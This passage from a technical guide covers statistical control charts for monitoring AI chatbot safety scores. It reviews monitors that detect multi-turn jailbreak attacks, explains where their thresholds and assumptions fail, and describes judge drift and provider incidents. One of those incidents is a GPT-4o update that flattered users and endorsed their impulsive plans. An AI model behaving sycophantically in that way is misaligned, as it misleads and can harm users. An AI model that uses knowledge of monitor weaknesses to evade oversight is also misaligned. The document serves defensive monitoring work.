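Both charts can be slower than the 3σ chart to detect a very large drop. A single score of 5.5, which is 5σ below the baseline, triggers the 3σ chart at once but raises the CUSUM total from zero to only 2.25, so the CUSUM doesn't signal until another low score arrives. Many operators therefore run a CUSUM and a 3σ chart together. In the running example, the pair would give a false alarm about every 410 days at worst.

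After fixing a fault, an operator may want to know quickly whether the fix worked. Starting the total at H/2 instead of zero makes the CUSUM more sensitive in its first few days. In calculations by Lucas and Crosier, this head start cut the delay for a 1σ shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms fell only from 465 to 430. The total in the ten-score series would have reached 2.5 on the seventh day with this head start.

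According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, such figures assume a known mean and standard deviation and a shift right at the start, which is unlikely in practice. A CUSUM is particularly sensitive to an error in μ because the error is added to the total every day. If the operator sets μ at 8.1 when the true mean is 8.0, the effective allowance shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15, and false alarms come about every 200 days instead of every 931. The same error shortens the interval on the 3σ chart from 741 days to about 390. An error of 0.1 points is typical for a mean estimated from 30 independent days.

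Wider limits protect against this. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies a resampling method by Gandy and Kvaløy to 100 simulated reference observations. The operator would have to raise L from 2.938 to 3.384 to be 90% sure of at least 465 observations between false alarms. The chapter says this slows detection only slightly, but illustrates the point with a single simulated series.

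### What the optimality theorem assumes

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case mean delay among all rules with at least a given average run length to a false alarm. The worst case covers every possible time of the change and every possible run of scores before it. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* identifies this criterion as Lorden's. Earlier work had shown that the CUSUM was optimal by this criterion only in the limit of very rare false alarms.

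The theorem assumes that the scores are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* states the remaining conditions for this kind of problem, which are that the operator knows both distributions and that only the time of the change is unknown.

A safety monitor rarely meets these conditions. An operator can estimate the pre-change distribution from reference data, but usually has to guess the size of the drop, and a CUSUM with K = σ/2 is optimal only when a normal mean falls by 1σ. A slow decline also violates them, because the mean keeps moving after the change. The run lengths in the table show that the CUSUM still works well for drops of other sizes, so its usefulness does not depend on the theorem. Correlated scores are a more serious problem, because they also invalidate the run lengths.

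### What autocorrelation does to the limits

On a chart of levels, a limit based on the true long-run σ keeps the same false alarm rate at each look even if scores are correlated. CUSUM and EWMA limits don't, because they depend on how much sums and averages of scores vary, and positive autocorrelation increases that variation.

For an AR(1) series, the long-run variance of the EWMA is larger than under independence by a factor of

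(1 + ρ(1−λ)) / (1 − ρ(1−λ)).

With λ = 0.2 and a nominal limit of three standard deviations, the effect is large:

| ρ | Where the nominal limit really is | Chance that z is below it on a normal day | Corrected limit in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.2 standard deviations | 0.00001 | 7.64 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.00135 | 7.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.025 | 7.24 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.080 | 6.93 |

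At ρ = 0.5, z would be below the uncorrected limit on about nine normal days a year. These days come in clusters, and a rough calculation gives one false alarm every 100 to 150 days, compared with one every 1,100 or so with the same limit and independent scores. Correlation affects the CUSUM to a similar degree. If the operator also estimates σ from moving ranges, which are too small when ρ is positive, z would be below the limit on about 30 normal days a year.

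Correcting an EWMA chart only requires multiplying the distance between μ and the limit by the square root of the factor above. In the ten-score series, z never falls below 7.478, so with ρ = 0.5 and a limit of 7.24, the chart would raise no alarm by the tenth day.

A CUSUM depends on the variance of a long sum, which grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). A simple correction is to multiply H by this factor and keep K the same, though this tends to make H larger than necessary. At ρ = 0.5, it raises H from 2.5 to 7.5 points. To find a less conservative value, an operator can simulate many series with the estimated ρ and choose the H that gives the desired run length. The operator can also run the CUSUM on residuals and multiply K by 1 − ρ, because only that fraction of a lasting drop remains in the residuals.

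None of these corrections restores the original detection speed, because correlated scores carry less information. At ρ = 0.5, with false alarms held to one in 930 days, a CUSUM of residuals needs more than 20 days to detect a 1σ drop, compared with 10 days when scores are independent.

### SafeDream's CUSUM inside a conversation

*SafeDream* (April 2026) applies a CUSUM to single conversations. A small network reads the internal state of the language model at each turn, before the model replies, and produces a risk score r between 0 and 1. The monitor converts the score to log-odds, log(r/(1−r)), so a risk of 0.99 counts about twice as much as a risk of 0.9. It then computes

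G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + log-odds(t) − κ),

where κ is the average log-odds in benign conversations, and raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. If G is high but still below the threshold, a second component simulates three further turns with harmful and with harmless user messages. A large gap between the two simulated totals also triggers an alarm.

The formula subtracts only the benign average κ, with no allowance. Benign scores therefore add zero on average, but because the total cannot fall below zero, chance tends to push it up. A CUSUM with K = σ/2 behaves the same way after a shift of 0.5σ, when it takes only 38 observations on average to raise an alarm. With independent normal noise, the expected total grows from 1.3 standard deviations after 5 turns to 7.4 after 100. This matters little in the main dataset, where conversations average about five turns, but a threshold tuned on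 that dataset would give many false alarms in long conversations.

The test of the monitor used one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and three sets of attack conversations. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a benign conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns. Lead is the mean number of turns between the alarm and the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers labelled harmful.

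| Dataset | Attack conversations | AUROC | False alarms, share of benign conversations | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | about 30,700 | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | about 4,000 | 0.912 | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | about 1,700 | 0.915 | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

The monitor caught 88.7% of attacks on XGuard-Train and 91.8% on SafeDialBench. None of the eight other methods tested had a lead of more than 0.55 turns before the first harmful reply. But the monitor's own lead depends heavily on how a harmful reply is defined. If one classifier's label is enough, the monitor's average alarm on XGuard-Train comes 1.53 turns after the first harmful reply instead of 1.11 turns before it.

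*SafeDream* also tested the monitor on XGuard-Train with some components removed:

| Version | Attacks caught | False alarms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete monitor | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without the CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| Without the simulated turns | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |

The CUSUM reduced false alarms, but the monitor also caught fewer attacks and caught them later. Raising the threshold on the version without the CUSUM might have had a similar effect, but the paper doesn't compare the two versions at equal false alarm rates. The last row is also hard to interpret, because the simulated turns can only add alarms, so removing them should not increase false alarms unless the training or the thresholds also changed.

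*SafeDream* justifies its use of the CUSUM by citing Moustakides's theorem, but the theorem does not apply here because successive risk scores depend on the same growing conversation, and the paper describes attacks that erode safety gradually instead of switching from one fixed distribution to another. Detection may also have been easier in the tests because GPT-4o wrote all the benign conversations, while the attacks came from other sources. Even at the reported rates, most alarms in ordinary use would be false. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, 10,000 conversations would produce about 9 correct alarms and 790 false ones.

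### Conversational risk accumulation

In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) compute a running score from three measures with fixed weights: how far the topic has moved from the start of the conversation, how much sensitive information the replies have disclosed in total, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. The score has no reset at zero, and its threshold does not come from an average run length, so it is neither a CUSUM nor an EWMA chart.

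The paper plots risk building up over 30 turns, using series that Mishra and colleagues constructed by hand to illustrate how the score should behave. They say that the plots are not evidence of detection. The average score was 0.08 in the benign series, 0.14 in a series where refusals became rarer and 0.24 in one where disclosures built up. Even in this constructed data, the series with rarer refusals peaked at 0.17, far below the suggested warning level of 0.45.

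Their benchmark used 1,200 generated conversations of eight user turns each, half harmful and half benign, on matching topics. Equal length matters because a running total tends to grow with every turn. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show how misleading length can be. They trained classifiers to predict which of 7,525 automated attacks had succeeded, using features such as the total distance a conversation had moved between topics. The AUROC was 0.991, mostly because successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. When they compared only the first six turns of conversations at least that long, the AUROC fell to 0.65–0.70.

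On the 240 test conversations in the benchmark by Mishra and colleagues, the weighted score did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.598. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, it flagged two-thirds of the benign ones. Smoothing did not help. The topic measure alone had an AUROC of 0.553 when they took its highest value and 0.538 when they took a moving average first. Accumulating or averaging cannot make up for a score that barely separates safe conversations from unsafe ones.

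A small neural network trained on the three measures and several other features did much better, with an AUROC of 0.993 and false alarms in 0.8% of benign conversations. Part of this performance came from memorised wording. On a second version of the benchmark with paraphrased templates, the AUROC fell to 0.829 and false alarms rose to 42.5%. A variant trained to ignore the type of harmful conversation scored 0.919 on both versions, with 17.5% false alarms on the paraphrased version. Neither network was reliable on new types of harmful conversation. When Mishra and colleagues trained the original network on two types of paraphrased conversation and tested it on the third, the AUROC was 0.914 for one type but 0.161 and 0.076 for the others, far worse than guessing.

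The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is unclear. For the variant calibrated on the first version of the benchmark, the text reports no false alarms on about 1,000 benign chats, but a table reports 60%.

The original network ranked human-written conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.919 on 750 attacks and 222 benign chats of three user turns each. But at the threshold chosen on the generated conversations, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 1.8% of the benign chats. An operator who adopts such a score would have to choose a new threshold using conversations from the actual service.

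## Keeping a baseline when scores change for harmless reasons

Even limits set from a service's own conversations go out of date. The mean score can fall because users start asking harder questions or a supplier replaces the judge model, even though the chatbot is as safe as before. To find out why scores fell, an operator needs a comparison that holds some of the possible causes fixed.

| Cause | What the scores look like | Comparison that separates it from a loss of safety |
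|---|---|---|
| Different mix of users or topics | A step or a drift, often after a news event or a marketing campaign | Scores within each topic or user group |
| Weekly cycle | A dip that returns every seven days | The same weekday in earlier weeks |
| New judge version | A step on one date, often in every group | The same old replies, scored by both judges |
| Model update | A step on one date, with or without an announcement | The same prompts, run before and after |
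| Turn number | A similar rise or fall in most conversations | Other conversations at the same turn |
| Learning from use | A drift with no new release | The same prompts, run on a frozen copy of the system |

A model update may actually reduce safety. Rerunning the prompts shows that the replies have changed, but someone still has to read old and new replies side by side to see whether the new ones are less safe or only shorter in a way that lowers the judge's score.

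### A change in the mix of conversations

Conversation topics can change a lot within months. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyses the WildChat collection of ChatGPT conversations, reports that one category grew from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June. The mix of users changes too. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes trends across all users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot to differences between people who started at different dates, rather than to individuals changing their habits. If safety scores drift down over a year, it is worth checking whether they also fall among users who joined in the same month.

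Suppose that 80% of the conversations in the running example are ordinary and average 8.5, while 20% are sensitive (about self-harm or medication, say) and average 6.0. The daily mean is

0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 8.0.

A news story then doubles the share of sensitive conversations to 40%, and the mean becomes

0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 6.0 = 7.5.

This is a drop of one standard deviation, and the CUSUM described earlier would signal it after about ten days, but the chatbot handles both kinds of conversation as well as before. More users now receive low-scoring replies, which may matter to the operator, but going back to an older model would not help them.

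The simplest fix is to stratify, which means keeping a separate chart for each group. Both charts stay level here, at 8.5 and 6.0. An operator who wants a single chart can weight the group means by their shares in the reference period, which gives 0.8 × 8.5 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 8.0 whatever the current shares are. With many groups, or with features such as language and message length, it is easier to subtract an expected score from each conversation and chart the average of

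s(i) − m(x(i)),

where s(i) is the score of conversation i, x(i) describes the user's request and m is the average score for such requests in the reference period. In the example, m is 8.5 or 6.0 and the average stays at zero under either mix.

The adjustment also helps when a favourable mix hides a real decline. If the sensitive share falls from 20% to 10% while both groups lose 0.25 points, the daily mean is 0.9 × 8.25 + 0.1 × 5.75 = 8.0, the same as before.

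Adjusting can also help the chart detect smaller drops. If the sensitive share varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it adds a standard deviation of 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.25 points to the daily mean. Removing this part reduces σ from 0.50 to 0.43, which moves a 3σ limit from 1.5 points below the mean to 1.3.

The three fixes differ in how strongly they respond to a decline in one group. If sensitive conversations drop from 6.0 to 5.0 while they make up 40% of traffic, the chart with fixed weights falls by 0.2 points, the chart of expected scores by 0.4 and the group's own chart by a full point. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this kind of decline by lowering quality within a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the milder version at any of three sampling rates, but separate monitors for each topic detected it at the same rates. Li divided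 the permitted probability of a false alarm among these monitors to keep the overall false alarm rate down.

An operator can also monitor the mix of requests. *Reliable and Interpretable Drift Detection in Streams of Short Texts* (Rabinovich, Vetzler and colleagues, 2023) applies change-point detection to customers' requests to task-oriented dialogue systems, an earlier kind of chatbot that sorts each request into one of a set of known intents. The method detects changes in the requests and helps explain what changed. If the request chart and the score chart shift on the same day, a change in the mix is the first explanation to check.

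### What not to adjust for

Adjusting for a feature is safe only if the system did not cause it. The topic of the user's first message qualifies, but the topic of the whole conversation may not, because the chatbot's replies influence it.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an investigation of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that a growing share of sessions used compaction, a feature in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Performance got worse with each compaction in a session. An operator who compared only sessions with the same number of compactions would see no change, even though users were getting worse results, partly because of compaction.

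Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, study a related problem in hospitals. When an algorithm predicts that a patient is at high risk, doctors tend to treat the patient, which may prevent the predicted event. Monitoring only untreated patients avoids this but leaves mostly low-risk cases, and their makeup shifts with doctors' trust in the algorithm. Feng and colleagues therefore compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. This works if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on that prediction and any other recorded factors included in the comparison, or if the bias from those decisions stays constant.

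A chatbot operator creates the same problem by sending risky conversations to human staff. The remaining conversations are easier, so the mean score rises even if the chatbot has not improved. Comparing conversations with the same risk score at the point of transfer would remove most of this effect, as long as the risk-scoring method has not changed.

### Weekly cycles and turn numbers

The mix of users often changes with the calendar. In *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026), students used an assistant called Syntea most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays. A service with both office workers and private users could easily have different safety scores at weekends.

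Suppose the chatbot averages 8.2 on weekdays and 7.5 at weekends. The overall mean is still 8.0, and if σ is 0.5 in total, 0.39 of it remains within each kind of day. The single limit of 6.5 is then too close to the weekend scores, where it gives false alarms at nearly four times the intended rate, and 1.7 points below a normal weekday. Separate limits would be 7.0 on weekdays and 6.3 at weekends. (Subtracting the score from seven days earlier also removes the cycle, but like any difference it doubles the variance when scores are independent.)

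Some of the cycle may come from the model. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics problem to the same version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.632 out of 1, with no long-term drift. Scores varied in daily and weekly cycles, with a range of 0.139 between the highest and lowest points. As an explanation, they suggest that providers may save computation when demand is high, but they did not test this.

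Tschisgale and Wulff put the rhythms' share of the variance at about 20%, which looks too high. A cycle with amplitude A contributes A²/2 to the variance, and the six cycles in the paper together contribute about 0.0007. The variance of an average of ten scores was about 0.007, so the share is closer to 10%. The result also comes from only one task and one model, but it is still a good reason to spread any scheduled test over different hours and days.

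The average score can fall at later turns even when no conversation gets worse, because conversations on different topics have different lengths. In the WildChat analysis, greetings and small talk averaged 1.05 turns and translation 1.35, while topics that needed repeated clarification took longer. For example, if one topic scores 9 at every turn and another scores 7, and the first makes up 80% of conversations at turn 1 but only 20% of those that reach turn 10, the average falls from 8.6 to 7.4. An operator can detect this by checking how the conversations that reached turn 10 scored at turn 1.

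### Fixed and moving reference periods

Systems that learn from use are harder to monitor because earlier periods may not resemble the present. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated such a system with five agents based on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with its own share of the answers to 50 questions. The answers to 40 questions never changed, while the other 10 changed from time to time, as the answer to a question about today's weather would. The agents questioned one another and stored what they learned. When they could not replace old answers, accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, the level of chance, so the system had to keep learning to stay useful.

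The monitor converted all the agents' answers at each step into a single number, so that steps with similar answers had similar numbers. It then set limits at

mean ± k × standard deviation,

with both quantities taken from a reference period. In the first version, the reference period was fixed at steps 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the number drifted below its old mean and crossed the lower limit again and again, although nothing was wrong. In the second version, the monitor recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps. The number then stayed mostly inside them, and the run of false alarms disappeared.

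Moving limits make even a sudden drop harder to detect, because the low scores enter the reference period and gradually lower the baseline. Suppose an operator of the daily chart uses the average of the last 30 days as the centre line and keeps σ at 0.5. After a lasting drop of 0.5 points, the 3σ chart has about a 25% chance of raising an alarm within 30 days, compared with 50% if the centre line had stayed at 8.0. From then on, the moving chart is centred on 7.5, while the fixed chart can still detect the drop each day. Moving limits can also hide a slow, harmful decline.

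Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect all harmful drift. Their proof covers only the kind of chart they tested, and it assumes that observations are independent and have a constant distribution while the system is healthy. They acknowledge that their own simulation does not meet this assumption.

Part of the difficulty also comes from their chart measuring any change in the answers, good or bad. Accuracy on the 40 unchanging questions stayed nearly perfect while the agents learned, so a chart of that accuracy with fixed limits would probably have given few false alarms. Safety scores are more like accuracy, since learning should not normally lower them. For many services, a sensible compromise is to use moving limits with a fixed floor, and to restart the fixed reference period only after a release has passed its tests.

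### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

Rerunning a fixed set of prompts on a schedule gives a comparison that changes in user traffic don't affect. If live scores fall while the scores for the fixed prompts stay level, the traffic has probably changed. If both fall, the cause is more likely to be the model, the software around it or the judge.

Such tests matter most for operators who rent a model through an API (a connection through which their software sends prompts to another company's servers), because providers can change the model without telling them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The method looks for prompts where two or more words are almost equally likely to begin the model's response, so the first word varies from run to run even at temperature 0. Even a tiny change to the model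 can make the response begin with the same word every time.

The method finds such prompts by sending many short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It samples the chosen prompts 50 times to record the initial split between answers, then repeats each prompt three times at every check. Chauvin and colleagues made small changes of known size to nine open models and measured how well the method separated changed models from unchanged ones. Its AUROC was 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The next-best method that used only the model's output reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

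They then checked 53 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change, defined as at least four days close to the initial split followed by at least four days far from it. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Two others may be related to another notice from the same company. The remaining five have no outside confirmation, so the experiment cannot show how many of the eight were real.

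The method detects that a model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe. The sensitivity that makes the prompts useful also means that a harmless hardware change could trigger it. A practical monitor would run this check every hour and, whenever it signals a change, send a larger set of safety prompts and score the replies. The larger set should also run at regular intervals, because the chosen prompts can miss a change that affects only certain topics.

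### Rescoring a fixed set of replies

If the judge changes, the scores for the fixed prompts change too, because the judge also scores the replies to them. To detect a change in the judge, the operator stores a few hundred old replies as a second control set and has the current judge rescore them on a schedule. The replies never change, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

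Fairly few replies are enough, because each reply's new score is compared with its own old score. In the earlier example, judge noise was 0.6 points per score, so the difference between a reply's old and new scores has a standard deviation of 0.85. The average difference over 200 replies has a standard error of only 0.06, so a judge that has become stricter by 0.3 points would stand out clearly.

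With both control sets, an operator can divide up a fall in the live scores:

fall due to the judge = fall for the fixed replies

fall due to the model = fall for the fixed prompts − fall for the fixed replies

fall due to the traffic = fall in live scores − fall for the fixed prompts.

If live scores fall by 0.9 points, scores on the fixed prompts by 0.5 and scores on the fixed replies by 0.3, the judge accounts for 0.3 of the live drop, the model for 0.2 and the traffic for 0.4. The calculation assumes that the change in the judge and the change in the model each affect all kinds of conversation equally. If the new judge is stricter only about medical advice, for example, the control sets need to contain the same share of medical advice as the live traffic.

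Li built an automatic version, in which people first label the stored replies and the monitor then tracks the gap between the judge's scores and these labels. If the gap changes before an alarm on the live scores, or within a set number of items after it, the monitor attributes the alarm to the judge. When Li switched the judge between versions of Google's Gemini, the monitor identified a judge change in 60 of 60 runs. Giving the judge stricter instructions was a harder test because it also lowered the live scores, and the monitor was right in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, it was right in all 240 runs.

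When the judge and the chatbot change together, the rule always attributes the change in scores to the judge. A real decline that coincides with a judge update would therefore go unnoticed until the operator had dealt with the judge. Running the old and new judges side by side for a few weeks would avoid this, if the old one is still available.

Li also tested the judge's recent gap at the 5% level after every new score, which the paper describes as the industry's usual practice. This gave false alarms in 75% of series in which nothing had changed, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test separately.

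*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) finds that adding a constant to the new scores is only sometimes enough to correct for a change of judge. A new judge can be stricter or more lenient overall, rank replies differently, or lose the ability to tell good replies from bad ones. The paper recommends a constant correction only for the first problem. If the ranking has changed, the operator should score the old replies again with the new judge, and if the judge can no longer tell replies apart, the operator should not use it. The operator can find out which of these has happened by having the new judge score the fixed replies before it scores anything important.

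### Declines that providers' own tests missed

Control sets detect only the failures that their prompts and scores cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company measured before the release. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests mostly covered malicious users, although some included questions about suicide and health. In a small trial with real users, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use.

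None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, and most results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI began the full rollback four days after the release started. The update had used thumbs ratings as a training signal, which makes them a poor independent check, and a control chart of user approval might well have gone up.

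A failure can also be too rare to move an average. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Two more bugs appeared that month. The benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and small trial releases that Anthropic relied on did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

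If each misrouted reply had scored two points lower, the overall mean would have fallen by 0.016 points at first and by 0.32 points in the worst hour. A separate chart for each type of server could have shown the full two-point drop for the misrouted requests. Conversations tended to stay on the server they started with, so a chart of the worst conversations would also have been more sensitive than a chart of single replies. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

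Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with its coding agent Claude Code. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes that affected different users at different times. One reduced how long the model reasoned by default. Another was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it also deleted reasoning at every later turn. The third was an instruction to the model to keep its messages short.

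Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. A fixed set of prompts might not have helped. The bug with deleted reasoning, for example, occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts a new session for each prompt would never have triggered it. The bug also didn't affect the API, so prompts sent through the API would not have revealed it. The instruction to write briefly had passed several weeks of testing, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set.

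The Codex investigation found no single large fault. Users had complained of a decline, but OpenAI's main product metrics showed none. Tibo describes how the team reran the same evaluations on different hardware, software versions and prompts. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that users were connecting more external tools to the agent, which made their setups more complex, so part of the perceived decline may have come from more demanding use.

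## Setting the alarm threshold from whole conversations

Even with a good baseline, a monitor that checks every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each turn of a safe conversation has a 5% chance of one and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 turns is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46.

If each turn independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 14% over 3 turns and 87% over 40. Lowering the rate to 0.43% per turn would bring the total for 12 independent turns down to 5%. But scores within a conversation are usually correlated, which makes the lower rate stricter than necessary. In the extreme case where all 12 scores in a conversation are identical, a rate of 5% per turn is also 5% per conversation.

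An operator can avoid this problem by setting the rate for the whole conversation. This is also the rate that matters to users, because a single alarm can interrupt a conversation or send it to a human reviewer.

### The lowest score of each safe conversation

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets the alarm threshold h from example conversations. The monitor raises an alarm at the first turn whose score is below h. A safe conversation therefore causes a false alarm exactly when its lowest score is below h, so that score is all the operator needs from each conversation to set h.

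The operator collects n conversations that people have labelled safe, notes the lowest score in each, and picks the highest h for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of these conversations with a lowest score below h, and α is the target false alarm rate. This is a simple case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed to put a limit on a model's average error without assuming a distribution for the data.

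With 199 safe conversations and a target of 5%, (k + 1)/200 must be at most 0.05, so at most 9 conversations can fall below the threshold h. The highest h that allows this is the tenth-lowest of the 199 numbers. If the ten lowest are 3.1, 3.8, 4.0, 4.4, 4.5, 4.9, 5.0, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5, then h is 5.5.

The guarantee follows from ranking the conversations by their lowest scores. A new safe conversation brings the total to 200. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 200. Its lowest score falls below h only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

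Setting the threshold for a 5% target requires at least 19 safe conversations, because with fewer, even k = 0 fails the condition. But 5% is far too high for a busy service, where 10,000 safe conversations a day would produce 500 false alarms. A 0.1% target would reduce that to 10, but it requires at least 999 safe conversations to set the threshold.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 conversations that the operator might have collected. The true rate varies between sets, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and is above 5% for nearly half of them. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a stricter version, which keeps the true rate below the target in a chosen share of possible sets, such as 90%. To be 90% sure of a rate below 5%, an exact binomial calculation allows only 5 of the 199 conversations below the threshold instead of 9. Their formula is slightly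 more cautious. The lower threshold misses more unsafe conversations.

### What the guarantee assumes

Correlation between turns does not invalidate the threshold, because the method never treats turns as separate observations. Each conversation's lowest score already reflects any correlation, both in the 199 reference conversations and in the new one. For 12-turn conversations with normal scores, the right threshold for a 5% rate is 2.63 standard deviations below the mean if the turns are independent, and 1.64 if all 12 scores in a conversation are identical. Given enough reference conversations, the method approximates the right value in both cases without estimating ρ.

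The 199 reference conversations and the new one have to be exchangeable, which means that any of the 200 could equally well have been the new one. This fails if many of the reference conversations come from the same few users or concern the same news story. If the 199 conversations have an effective sample size of 40, the standard deviation of the true false alarm rate rises from 1.5 to about 3.4 percentage points. Using one conversation per user removes much of the dependence between conversations.

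Exchangeability also fails if conversations change after the operator sets the threshold. Suppose that ordinary conversations make up 80% of safe traffic and have a false alarm rate of 2%, while sensitive ones make up the other 20% and have a rate of 17%. The overall rate is 5%, but it rises to 8% if the share of sensitive conversations doubles. Longer conversations also raise the rate. A threshold that gives a 5% rate over 5 independent turns gives about 19% over 20 turns.

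Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an operator who knows how the mix has changed can correct for it by weighting the reference conversations. In this example, each ordinary conversation would get a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each sensitive one a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The correction assumes that scores within each group have stayed the same. For unknown changes, their paper gives an upper limit on the error rate, but this limit sums a term for each reference conversation. With 199 of them, the limit is so high that it rules out almost no error rates unless the change is tiny.

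Xie doubts that exchangeability holds for deployed language models, partly because users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops. When a monitor signals a new regime, the old calibration may no longer be valid, and Xie suggests rebuilding it with new data. In practice, an operator should recalibrate after every change to the model or the judge.

The labels need to come from a source other than the monitor's scores. If the operator counts a conversation as safe only when the judge never scored it below 5, the reference set will exclude the safe conversations that the judge scored too low. The threshold will then be too high, and false alarms will exceed the target. If some unsafe conversations are labeled safe, their low scores will tend to pull the threshold down, and the monitor will miss more failures.

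### Calibrating the difference rule in the same way

The same step should work for the difference rule, though this is an inference from the method, since Schirmer and colleagues tested only thresholds on levels. The operator would record the largest fall between successive scores in each safe conversation and set the limit at the tenth-largest of the 199 falls. At most 9 of these conversations would then exceed the limit, and a new safe conversation would exceed it with a probability of 5%. The argument about ranks applies to any single number that the operator computes from a conversation, so the highest total that a CUSUM reaches would work too.

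Setting the same false alarm rate per conversation allows a fair comparison of levels and differences. In the earlier example, normal levels varied more between conversations (τ = 1.5) than scores did within them (σ = 0.5). With six independent turns and a 5% false alarm rate per conversation, an alarm on levels requires a score about 3.2 points below the common mean, and an alarm on differences requires a fall of about 1.6 points. At the first check after a sudden drop of 2.5 points, the chance of an alarm is about 34% with levels and 89% with differences. Levels do better when all conversations have the same normal level.

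An operator who wants both rules has to divide the 5% between them. With a target of 2.5% each, at most 4 of the 199 safe conversations may cross each limit.

### Likelihood ratios instead of raw scores

Schirmer and colleagues compared their threshold with a more elaborate monitor that Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, built to stop AI agents early when a task is going to fail. E-valuator takes the scores of a run so far and computes a likelihood ratio:

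M(t) = P(scores so far, if the run will fail) / P(scores so far, if it will succeed).

Among runs that will succeed, M averages 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α in such a run is therefore at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. The steps don't have to be independent, because both probabilities refer to the whole sequence of scores.

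In practice these probabilities are unknown. E-valuator therefore trains a small classifier for each step number to estimate the chance p that the run will succeed, given its scores so far, and calculates

M(t) = (1 − p)/p × π/(1 − π),

where π is the share of all runs that succeed. If 80% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this one a 20% chance, M is 4 × 4 = 16, which is just short of an alarm. At a 10% chance, M is 9 × 4 = 36.

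Classifier errors can push the false alarm rate above α. A calibrated version of e-valuator therefore replaces the fixed limit of 20 with one based on the highest M that each successful run reached in a separate set of examples. This is the same calibration step as before, applied to M instead of the raw score, and it also assumes exchangeable runs. Inaccurate classifiers then make the monitor miss more failures, but they don't raise the false alarm rate above α.

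### Results on mathematics and harmful conversations

In the mathematics test by Schirmer and colleagues, the monitor had to spot wrong solutions while a model was still writing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate model scored each step for correctness.

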